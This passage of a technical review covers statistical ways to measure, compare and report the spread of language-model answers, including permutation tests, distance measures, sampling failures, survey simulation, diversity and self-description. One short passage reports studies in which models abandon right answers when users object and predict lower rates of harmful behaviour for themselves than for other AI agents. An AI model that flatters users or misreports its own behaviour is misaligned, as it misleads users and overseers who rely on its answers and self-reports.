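A *permutation test* makes this precise. If the new sentence had no effect, every way of assigning the labels "old prompt" and "new prompt" to the answers would be equally likely. The developer pools the twenty answers (nine Canberra, seven Sydney, two Melbourne and two Perth), splits them at random into two sets of ten and measures the distance again. Of all the possible splits, 62% give a distance of at least 0.30. If each set had 100 answers in the same proportions, fewer than one split in a thousand would give a distance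 that large.

With larger samples, a computer tries $B$ randomly chosen deals. If $c$ of them give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(1+c)/(1+B)$.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, apply this test to free text without sorting the answers into groups:

1. Draw the same number of answers to the old and the new prompt, and compute an embedding of each.
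2. Measure the similarity of every pair of old answers, and of every pair made up of one old and one new answer.
3. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two collections of similarities, which serves as the size of the effect.
4. Shuffle the answers between the prompts many times and repeat steps 2 and 3 to get a p-value.

They shuffle answers instead of similarities because each answer belongs to many pairs, so the similarities are not independent. Shuffling requires no new calls to the model.

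A small p-value shows that the meaning of the answers shifted. As Rauba and colleagues point out, a large one shows only that the test found no difference in the similarities, not that the distributions are the same. The test can also miss a change because it never compares two new answers with each other. Suppose the old prompt gets Canberra half the time and Sydney half the time, and the new one always gets Canberra. Two old answers match half the time, and so do an old and a new answer, so the two sets of similarities look alike even though the total variation distance between the answer distributions is 0.5. Repeating the test with the prompts' roles reversed would reveal the change, since two new answers always match.

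### The same model under changed conditions

Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work at a Spanish bank and a Spanish insurer, use these distances to manage the risks of deploying a model. One of their tests concerns a borrower who earns €60,000 a year, pays €24,000 towards debts and has missed no payments. The prompt defines a medium risk as debt payments between 30% and 50% of income, so the right answer is medium, because this borrower's payments are 40% of income. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered each of five wordings of the prompt 100 times at each of three temperatures.

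The share of right answers depended strongly on the wording of the prompt. Telling the model to review the ratio before answering didn't solve the problem, and some versions of that instruction made it worse. With one wording, the model had to give the category first and explain it afterwards. It sometimes wrote "High risk", calculated the ratio, and then corrected itself to "Medium risk". Those responses are errors if the first category counts as the answer, but the model was right every time with this wording if the whole response counts.

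Their other test used the question about the best music album ever. The table shows the results at temperature 0.8 when an earlier message told the model something about the user or the user's taste. Each row is based on 50 runs.

| Added information | Share of *The Dark Side of the Moon* | Total variation from baseline | Jensen–Shannon (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 90% | – | – |
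| User is female | 100% | 0.10 | 0.052 |
| User is Spanish | 80% | 0.10 | 0.014 |
| User is American | 36% | 0.54 | 0.245 |
| "Overrated" | 74% | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| Dislikes Pink Floyd | 18% | 0.72 | 0.444 |
| Dislikes the album | 0% | 0.90 | 0.769 |

The rows for female and Spanish users show how the two measures differ. A tenth of the probability moved in each, but the divergence is almost four times as large for female users. The baseline's only other album, *Abbey Road*, disappeared for them, and Jensen–Shannon divergence gives extra weight to answers that occur in only one of the distributions. This weighting can mislead in small samples, which often miss rare answers.

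Garcia-Lorite and Merino treat a change in a share as real if it exceeds 6 percentage points, or three answers out of 50. This threshold is too lenient, because with a true share of 90%, two samples of 50 from an unchanged model would differ by more than that about a quarter of the time. Some of their smaller effects do hold up when the three temperatures are combined. For example, female users got *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 147 of 150 runs and male users in 134, a difference that would rarely occur by chance. Whether such a difference matters depends on the task. Garcia-Lorite and Merino call any difference between groups a bias, and reserve "discrimination" for differences that harm one of them.

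A distance measures the size of a change but doesn't show whether it is an improvement. To judge that, someone has to decide which answers are undesirable. If the aim is to keep the model from recommending *The Dark Side of the Moon*, the message about disliking Pink Floyd cuts the undesirable share from 90% to 18%, a relative reduction of 80%. If each answer $i$ has a cost $C_i$, the expected loss is $\sum_i p_i C_i$. Suppose wrongly rating a borrower as high risk costs a bank €200 in lost business. If that happens in 15% of runs, the expected loss is €30 per application, and a safeguard that lowers the rate to 5% reduces the loss to €10.

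Safeguards need testing in the form in which they will run. At temperature 2.0, the album still made up 4% of answers with the message about disliking it. When the same statement was in the prompt with the question, or in an uploaded file, the album never appeared in 300 runs.

After deployment, a company can repeat the test each month and measure the distance from earlier results. Comparing only with the previous month could miss a slow drift, so the company should also keep the original distribution. Banks have little official guidance on this. The US rules on model risk, revised in 2026, exclude generative AI because it is new and changing quickly.

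### When the right distribution is known

A fair coin requires no reference sample because its distribution is already known. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) told several models to flip a coin. Llama-3 answered heads in all 660 flips at temperatures from 0 to 1. People favour heads too, although they also produce plenty of tails. In earlier research, more than 80% of the coin-flip sequences that people invented started with heads.

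*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports similar failures in GPT-4o, with 200 calls per test. The model said heads 85% of the time. When told to pick a random whole number from 1 to 100, it said 42 in 78% of calls, and after an instruction not to pick 42, it said 37 in 52% of calls. When told to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it always answered A, and with the probabilities swapped, it always answered B. Its answers therefore reflected which option should be more common, but not by how much. On some of these tasks, getting the right proportions would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2.

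The model described the target distributions much more accurately than it sampled from them. When it wrote out the probabilities or a list of typical draws, its average total variation distance from the target was 0.03. With one draw per call, the distance was at least 0.43 for every prompt tested, even with step-by-step instructions for sampling.

Post-training seems to be part of the cause. In the open model OLMo-2, the average distance was 0.24 for the base model and grew at each of three stages of post-training, reaching 0.44. In another model, Qwen2.5, further training on code rather than instructions didn't increase the distance.

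*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) finds the same gap between knowing and doing in Gemini and Qwen3 models, whose samples failed statistical tests with p-values near zero. A p-value alone doesn't show how large the bias is, because with enough samples even a tiny bias produces a p-value near zero.

Reasoning before the answer doesn't supply randomness by itself. In a log from *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), a model has to answer 1 with probability 0.75. It proposes flipping three fair coins and answering 0 only if all three are heads, which would give 1 with probability 0.875. It then assumes that the flips came out tails, heads, tails.

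These failures affect practical tasks. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that when models write multiple-choice questions, the right answers cluster in certain positions even when the prompt asks for an even spread. A program could pick the position at random and tell the model where to put the answer. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs no such program. The model compares two strings position by position, turns the results into a number between 0 and 1, and uses that number to choose an answer. If both strings come from the same biased source, each is equally likely to have the higher character in any position, so the bias cancels. The method came closest to the target in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution, but it requires a model that can do the arithmetic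 reliably.

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) train the model instead. They measure success by *excess* total variation, which subtracts the distance that a perfect sampler would show by chance. For example, ten tosses of a fair coin differ from an even split by 0.12 on average.

During training, the model answers the same prompt many times. The training method only uses differences between answers within this group, so giving the whole group one score for how well it matches the target teaches the model nothing. Arabi and colleagues therefore give each answer its own reward, which is twice the difference between its target probability and its share of the other answers. Suppose the target is a fair coin and ten answers contain eight heads and two tails. For each head, seven of the other nine answers are also heads, so its reward is 2 × (0.5 − 0.78) = −0.56. Each tail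 gets 2 × (0.5 − 0.11) = 0.78, so the model becomes more likely to say tails.

Before training, a small Qwen model gave heads a probability of 0.678 when the prompt specified 0.005. Training lowered this to 0.041, still about eight times the specified value. On kinds of distribution the model hadn't trained on, the median excess distance was still 0.38.

### A harder reference

In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) calculate the right distribution for a much harder task, predicting the output of an unknown program from a few examples. They define a tiny programming language with five instructions and enumerate all 86 million valid programs with up to 13 instructions. In the simplest version, each extra instruction halves a program's weight. The examples rule out every program that doesn't reproduce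 them, and the weights of the remaining programs give the exact probability of each possible output.

Suppose three programs remain, with five, six and seven instructions. Their weights are in the ratio 4:2:1. If the shortest outputs 01 and the other two output 10, the reference assigns a probability of 57% to 01 and 43% to 10.

A model's score depends on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its probabilities and the reference. A perfect match scores 1, typing symbols at random scores 0.5, and the worst possible predictor scores 0. Of the 46 models whose token probabilities were available, 45 scored below 0.5, although the best models tested got up to 92% of the answers right. A version of GPT-5.6 got 86% right but scored 0.33. An accurate model can score low because the score depends on how it divides the probability among the alternatives as well as on the answer it gives.

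The reference is optimal only for someone who shares its assumptions. The models were told that one fixed program had produced the examples, but not the language or the weights, so a model with other reasonable expectations would also score badly. The test questions also left out very short outputs, which made the reference overestimate the chance that an output had ended. When its estimate was at least 50%, the output had ended only 20% of the time, and the models' average estimate was much closer, at 24%. Scoring only the predicted bits removes this problem, but 69 of 80 test runs still did worse than random typing.

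Another result doesn't depend on distances. As the number of examples grew, the models lost about one right answer for every two they gained. The reference lost one for every nine it gained, and always recovered it.

### Comparing a model with people

Researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents need them to reproduce the spread of human answers as well as the average. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this, using an unpublished survey from 2010 that the models are unlikely to have seen in training. In the survey, 52 Koreans in their twenties imagined shopping for instant noodles under 12 promotions and said whether they would buy any, which of three brands they would choose, and how many packs they would buy. Ten models answered the same questions in the role of these respondents.

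Total variation is a poor measure for the number of packs because it treats five and six packs as just as different as five and fifty. Moon and colleagues used the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the average distance the probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The table shows two of the models and two predictors made from the human answers.

| Predictor | Error in the average (packs) | Wasserstein distance (packs) |
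|---|---|---|
| All human answers pooled, used for every promotion | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 1.81 |
| The exact human average for each promotion, every time | 0 | 2.67 |

Qwen's error in the average is half of Gemini's, but Gemini's distribution is closer to the human one. The predictor in the last row has no error in the average, yet eight of the ten models have distributions closer to the human one than the predictor's is.

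No model beat the pooled human answers on either measure. This comparison is demanding because a researcher who needs a model to replace a survey doesn't have those answers, and because the promotions had little effect on what people bought. Several models did beat the pooled answers on the choice of brand.

Averages also hid a failure on the simplest question, whether to buy any noodles. Four models said yes under every promotion, so their answers showed no response to the promotions. Their average error was still below 5 percentage points, because people nearly always bought some too. Having models reason before answering made their distributions match people's slightly less well overall. Moon and colleagues suggest that writing a justification commits the model to a narrower range of answers.

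A model's average answer can also be wrong. In the survey of 598 people that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used, European Americans expressed emotions such as pride and anger more strongly than ones that connect people, such as friendliness and guilt. Latin Americans did the reverse. All six models gave both groups the Latin American pattern, and raising the temperature didn't fix this.

### Matching a population without representing anyone in it

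Suppose half of a population favours two policies and the other half opposes both. A model that answers yes to each policy half the time, in separate conversations, matches the population exactly on each question. But if we treat its two answers as coming from one simulated person, that person supports only one of the policies half the time, which nobody in the population does. The total variation distance is zero for each question and 0.5 for the pairs of answers. If the questions were asked again, most people would repeat their answers, while the model's answer to each would change half the time.

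The spread can therefore come from randomness within each simulated person, while in the population it comes from differences between people. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models reproduce those differences.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, GPT-4o played 100 described people and answered questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys. Its answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the real results. Varying the order of the options and the phrasing between calls reduced the distance by 21%. The paper presents this as a way to reflect real differences between people, but much of the added variety comes from the model's sensitivity to order and phrasing, so the overall distribution can get closer to the real one without any simulated person becoming more realistic. Asking the model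 directly for the percentages, without simulating people, worked better, with a distance of 0.22.

Whether a model's answers should match a population's depends on what the model is used for. A model that forecasts a survey should reproduce mistaken beliefs as often as people hold them, but a model that answers factual questions shouldn't give a false answer 30% of the time just because 30% of people believe it. Even on questions of opinion, a user would learn more from an answer that describes how opinion is divided than from a single opinion picked at random in proportion to how many people hold it.

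### Variety on open-ended questions

Some prompts have so many good answers that repetition is a fault. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts how many distinct answers a model gives in a fixed number of tries. One of its prompts, quoted in *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), is "Roll a make-believe 20-sided die." Zhang, Diddee and colleagues found that 20 leading models produced much less variety than human writers, and that larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family.

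Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether different models also repeat each other. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, and measured the similarity of the responses' embeddings. The average similarity among one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success. In the best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the responses seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

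Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much these numbers show. Jiang and colleagues compared against responses to unrelated prompts, which have a similarity of only about 0.1. But two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ, as when one metaphor compares time to a river and another compares it to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues measured such pairs and got a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Some convergence remains after this correction, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

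They also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. In 750 new responses from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver. In responses from 43 of the models in the original study, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. The responses vary little because one idea dominates, but they do include many rare ideas. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

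A comparison with people would help show how unusual this is, since the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdsourced answers but didn't use it because they suspected language models had written most of the answers. The current version of Jiang and colleagues' paper describes the unrelated prompts as a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline. The comparison with human writers in *NoveltyBench* is more direct evidence that models lack variety, though it used different prompts.

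### Restoring variety

Because the rare ideas are already in the distribution, a different prompt may bring them out. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among responses that could be sorted by idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% across 12 topics. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of responses too unclear to sort roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and the study didn't measure the quality of the metaphors.

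Zhang and colleagues found that asking for another answer while the earlier ones are still in the conversation also helps. The user gets more varied answers within that conversation, but answers don't become more varied across separate conversations.

In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) had four models reason in one of 14 other languages before answering in English. On the *NoveltyBench* prompts, Qwen3-8B's average number of distinct answers in 15 tries rose from 4.3 to 5.4. An automated quality score out of 100 fell by 1 to 2 points on average, depending on the model. The drop was sometimes larger, as when reasoning in Hebrew raised one model's count from 5.7 to 7.4 but lowered its quality score from 96 to 89.

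Training can reward variety directly, but the result depends on how variety is measured. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recommend a city to visit. With a reward for quality alone, it kept recommending the same city. When they added a reward for the average distance between answers, it recommended mostly two cities, because two groups of answers that are far apart already give a large average distance.

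Their preferred measure is the determinant of the matrix of similarities between answers. For two answers with similarity $a$, it is $1-a^2$, which is zero if they are identical. With more answers, it is zero whenever any two are identical, so splitting the answers between two cities no longer gives a high score. Training with this measure produced the widest range of cities.

A setting $\alpha$ determines how much variety counts relative to quality. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues report more variety without a loss of quality on tasks such as summarising and story writing. However, their quality scores come from a reward model, and their experiments with different settings show a trade-off between variety and quality.

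## Reporting the distribution to a reader

Someone who asks a model for Australia's capital ten times may need to report the answers to a reader who doesn't want to read all ten. The table shows five shorter ways to report them.

| Form | Example | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with a number | Canberra (60%) | The other cities, and whether there was one rival or several |
| Hedged sentence | It's probably Canberra. | The other cities and all the shares |
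| List with shares | Canberra 60%, Sydney 20%, Melbourne 10%, Perth 10% | Everything else in the answers, such as reasons |
| Written summary | Usually Canberra, sometimes Sydney, occasionally Melbourne or Perth | The exact shares |
| Picture | A bar for each city | The wording of the answers |

None of these examples gives the number of samples. "Six of ten answers said Canberra" takes little more space than "Canberra (60%)" and shows the reader that the share is a rough estimate. Readers are also less likely to mistake it for a 60% chance that Canberra is right, which would be a fair reading only if the shares were calibrated.

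A hedge also depends on how the reader understands it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) compares an answer's *decisiveness* with how rarely the model contradicts the answer when sampled again. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the answer, judging by its wording. For example, a flat "The capital is Canberra" has a decisiveness near 1, even if only 60% of the samples agree with it. The best current models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on this kind of match, where 1 is perfect. The measure gives all levels of agreement equal weight, so a model that never hedged would score about 0.5.

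### Testing a written summary

A written summary can include alternatives, rough shares and supporting details in one or two sentences. To test whether it does so faithfully, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, first define an ideal summary. Let $A$ be the sampled answers, $S$ the summary and $B$ the model's next answer. The summary is ideal if

$$p(B \mid S) = p(B \mid A)$$

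A good summary lets someone who has read nothing else predict the next answer as well as someone who has read all the samples. A summary fails if it omits Perth, because its reader won't expect that answer, or if it adds Brisbane, which the samples give no reason to expect.

Whole answers are hard to predict, so Kirchhof and colleagues use single words. They prove that, under mild conditions, a summary is ideal exactly when it supports the same predictions as the samples for every missing word in a new answer. Their test, SelfReflect, works as follows:

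1. Draw 50 answers to a question and obtain the summary to be tested.
2. Draw 50 more answers and hide one word at a time, skipping common words such as "the".
3. Give a second model, the judge, the question, the incomplete answer and the first 50 answers, and record the probabilities it gives to possible missing words.
4. Repeat step 3 with the summary in place of the 50 answers.
5. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities and average it over all the hidden words.

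Suppose a judge must predict the missing word in a new answer, "The capital is ___." After reading samples like those in the Australia example, a good judge would give Canberra about 60% and Sydney about 20%. If the judge instead reads a summary that lists only Canberra, it will give Canberra nearly 100%, and the distance between the two predictions will be large. A summary that lists all four cities with their rough frequencies will make the distance smaller, so lower scores are better.

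To validate SelfReflect, Kirchhof and colleagues had one model answer 1,000 questions and another write good and bad summaries of the answers. The bad summaries changed key facts but kept the style. SelfReflect gave the good summary the better score in 99.8% of cases. This test was easy, and a language model asked to rate the summaries did so in 99.0%. A harder test compared good summaries with "almost good" ones, which contained nothing false but left out some possibilities and details. SelfReflect gave the good summary the better score in 94.2% of these cases, while the language model did so in only 47.9%.

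SelfReflect was less sensitive to how likely each answer was, giving "most likely X, but it could also be Y" a better score than a plain "X or Y" in 74% of cases. Its agreement with human raters was nearly as high as the agreement among the raters (0.690 compared with 0.723, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The SelfReflect score is better suited to comparing methods than to judging a single summary. On multiple-choice questions, where the true distance is easy to calculate, a language model ranked the summaries for individual questions more accurately than SelfReflect did. When scores were averaged over 1,000 questions, both ranked the kinds of summary perfectly. SelfReflect also ignores length, so a summary that repeated all 50 answers would probably get an excellent score.

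### Can a model describe its own answers?

Drawing many samples takes time, so a model that could describe its distribution when asked would be convenient. Kirchhof and colleagues tried this with 16 instruction-tuned models on three sets of factual questions. They compared the greedy answer with two kinds of self-description, one written directly and one after step-by-step reasoning about the possible answers. They also had each model summarise samples of its own answers. The table gives SelfReflect scores, in thousandths, for four of the models.

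| Model | Greedy answer | Direct description | Description after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Descriptions written after reasoning scored worse than the greedy answer for 13 of the 16 models, and the other three improved by only two points. Summarising 20 samples beat the greedy answer for every model except the smallest, where the two tied. These summaries were about as good as ones people wrote from the same kind of samples. Four models trained to reason with reinforcement learning did no better at describing themselves, but they too wrote good summaries when given samples.

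The greedy answer is hard to beat because it is a perfect summary whenever a model always gives the same answer. Qwen2.5 72B gave several different answers to 46% of the questions, and the greedy answer leaves out all but one of them. But when this model reasoned about possible answers, it often described alternatives even though its samples all agreed. This happened on 36% of all questions, or about two thirds of those with only one sampled answer. It seems to have listed answers that someone might plausibly give rather than ones it would give itself.

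Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found something similar when models predicted their own behaviour. They measured how often 12 model configurations did things such as abandoning a right answer when a user objected, then asked the models to predict those rates. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched a model's measured rates just as well, at 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves matched them better, at 0.35.

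Frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 predicted their own behaviour no more accurately than smaller models did. The models were also biased in their own favour, predicting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Researchers disagree about whether models have special knowledge of themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict that behaviour. Critics reply that a model predicts similar models well, and that it is most similar to itself. The practical problem for a report to a reader is that such training may change the behaviour the model is meant to describe. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour,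 the models got better at some narrow predictions, but their behaviour also changed, so they were partly describing how they behaved before the training.

A model can also describe a distribution correctly when its own answers don't follow it. Arabi and colleagues tested a small Qwen model that could restate the distribution in its prompt for at least 90% of targets in five common families, but its samples were far from those distributions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, the percentages GPT-4o gave for survey questions estimated public opinion better than its sampled answers did. Those percentages would have misled someone who wanted to know what GPT-4o itself would answer.

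Samples therefore remain the safest basis for a summary. In tests by Kirchhof and colleagues, sampling increased the generation time from about 1.6 to 4.5 seconds. The summaries contained the right answer more often than the greedy answers did (76% compared with 71%), but they were about twice as long and so had more room to include it.

### Training a model to answer with a list

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to write a list of answers in a single response. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards one right answer. Their method, Multi-Answer RL, has the model reason once, write $K$ different answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$, and receive a point for each answer that is in the set $Y$ of right ones. In one version the model also states a confidence $q_i$ for each answer, and the reward is

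$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in Y] \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl(q_i - \mathbf{1}[a_i \in Y]\bigr)^2$$

The second part is the *Brier score*, which penalises confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones. If an answer is right with probability 0.4, the expected penalty is smallest when the model's stated confidence is 0.4, so exaggerating the confidence doesn't reduce the penalty.

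In one example, a patient has a fever and is coughing up blood. The model suggests tuberculosis with a confidence of 0.40, and pneumonia and bronchitis with 0.30 each. If the answer key contained tuberculosis and pneumonia, the model would get two points minus a penalty of (0.36 + 0.49 + 0.09)/3, or 1.69 in total.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on three tasks. In the first, the model reads a patient's symptoms and history and suggests diagnoses, several of which may count as right. In the second, it answers factual questions from which the researchers removed some of the needed evidence, and in the third, it solves short programming problems. The table compares lists of three answers with three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer. None of these answers include stated confidences. For the separate samples, "first answer" means one sample picked at random.

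| Task | Trained to give | Right answers per set | First answer right | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | One answer | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| | A list | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |
| Incomplete evidence | One answer | 0.17 | 19% | 1,466 |
| | A list | 0.27 | 19% | 544 |
| Code | One answer | 0.98 | 29% | 512 |
| | A list | 1.35 | 49% | 235 |

The lists contained more right answers and took fewer tokens because the model reasoned once instead of three times. But on diagnosis, the first answer was right less often, 42% of the time instead of 50%. With stated confidences the gap was larger, 43% compared with 55%. The format may explain most of the drop, since the model trained to give one answer also fell to 42% when the researchers asked it for three. The reward for right answers also doesn't depend on their order, so a right diagnosis gets the same reward in third place as in first.

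Some of the gains are hard to interpret. For incomplete evidence, the table lists 0.17 right answers per set of three for the single-answer model, but 19% accuracy for one sample picked at random from the set. The two figures can't both describe the same samples, since a set contains at least one right answer whenever the sample picked from it is right. On code, the lists also contained more distinct programs, but distinctness was measured by the programs' structure rather than their ideas. In one example, two of the three programs use the same method, comparing the lengths of two numbers written as text, and differ only in whether they store the text first.

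The stated confidences were well calibrated on diagnosis but not on the questions with missing evidence. The model's confidences tended to add up to 1, even though its three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time. A "none of these" option might help, since the model could assign the remaining probability to it. A prompt in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) requires such an option in every list.

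The reward compares a list like this with an answer key, not with the model's answer distribution, which the list appears to report. If Multi-Answer RL worked perfectly on the Australia question, the model would put Canberra first with a confidence near 100%, even if only 60% of its answers had named Canberra before training. That would be a better answer but an inaccurate report of the earlier model. Puri and colleagues hope for models that explore "their full internal distribution", but their results show only that a new distribution contains more right answers. Scoring the lists with SelfReflect against samples from the original model would test whether they also describe that model's distribution.

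A list is also only one sample. On diagnosis, ten lists of three from the trained model contained about eight different diagnoses on average, so the lists must have varied. A user who sees one list still misses answers the model might have given, though fewer than a user who sees one answer.

Training can instead teach a model to report its existing distribution. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) samples answers from a model, measures how well they agree, and adds hedges that express the level of agreement. The model then trains on these hedged answers. The answers come from ordinary sampling rather than greedy decoding, so that training doesn't favour the leading answer. The trained model is meant to give each answer as often as before, but with a suitable hedge. A user would still see only one of the possible answers.

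### Showing the answers as a picture

A bar chart is enough for ten city names. For longer answers, Reif and colleagues built GROVE, the visualisation tool they showed to the researchers they interviewed. It draws each answer as a path from word to word and merges words that are identical or similar in meaning into a single point. Users can adjust how similar the words have to be. "The capital is Sydney" and "The capital city is Canberra" would share their opening words and then branch. Words that occur in many answers appear larger.

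Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain list of answers in three experiments with crowdworkers, who read descriptions of monsters and places for an imaginary fantasy game. They had every participant use both formats, and excluded from the analysis those who ran out of time on one of them.

| Task | Recruited | Analysed | More accurate format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two sets is more varied | 47 | 36 | Graph, by 12 points |
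| Answer questions about 20 outputs from one prompt | 44 | 26 | List, by 6 points |
| Find differences between 20 outputs from each of two prompts | 40 | 40 | List, by 10 points |

The graph helped people judge overall variety, while the list was better for details such as which name occurred most often or which prompt had produced a sentence. In the first experiment, the set counted as more varied was the one sampled at a temperature 0.1 higher. By chance, some of those sets may not have been more varied, which would make both formats look less accurate than they were.

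In all three experiments, participants said the graph was better for understanding the range and distribution of the outputs, but in two of them they answered more questions correctly with the list. Most liked the idea of combining the formats, but the experiments didn't test a combination. For stories about Seattle sampled at temperature 1, the graph was too tangled to read and showed only that the stories differed.

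### What readers make of several answers

One argument for showing several answers is that a single fluent reply makes people trust a model too much. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tested this with 19 participants, nearly all of them graduate students. Each participant had one question and saw GPT-4's answers to it in three formats: one answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted. The format had no significant effect on their ratings of trust, mental effort or how human the system seemed. Reif and colleagues cite this study as showing that single responses foster undue trust. Its measurements don't support that claim, but the study had too few participants to rule it out.

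In interviews, many participants treated agreement among the answers as a sign of reliability. One said that if the main answer were always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." When the answers disagreed, one person concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about, while another thought the variety made it look knowledgeable.

A logic puzzle in the study shows how agreement among answers can mislead a reader. Keira is the oldest child in her family, Clarissa is the youngest in hers, and each has a brother. Olive has a sister. The puzzle asks which of the three women has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa. In one set of ten GPT-4 answers, eight began by wrongly naming Keira, although some went on to contradict themselves.

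People may also become less confident without changing their minds. In a small study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), seeing ChatGPT change its answer was one reason participants' confidence fell. But when participants answered the same questions again in the second part of the study, they changed their own answers in only three of 47 cases.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing a model's alternative answers helps people answer correctly. The researchers selected questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed crowdworkers the two answers the model gave as most likely, with a short explanation of each. The workers' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17 points on questions the model got right and by 5 points,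 which could be chance, on questions the model got wrong. Workers also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) also found that showing people a second option didn't stop them from following bad advice. But in that experiment, whenever the recommended option was wrong, the alternative was even worse, so considering the alternative could not have helped.

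None of these experiments showed people how often the model gave each answer, so the effect of including those shares in a list is still unknown. The order of the list could matter a great deal. In the earlier example about Turkey, Istanbul would come first with 60% and Ankara second with 30%, so a reader who stopped at the first line would come away with the wrong capital.
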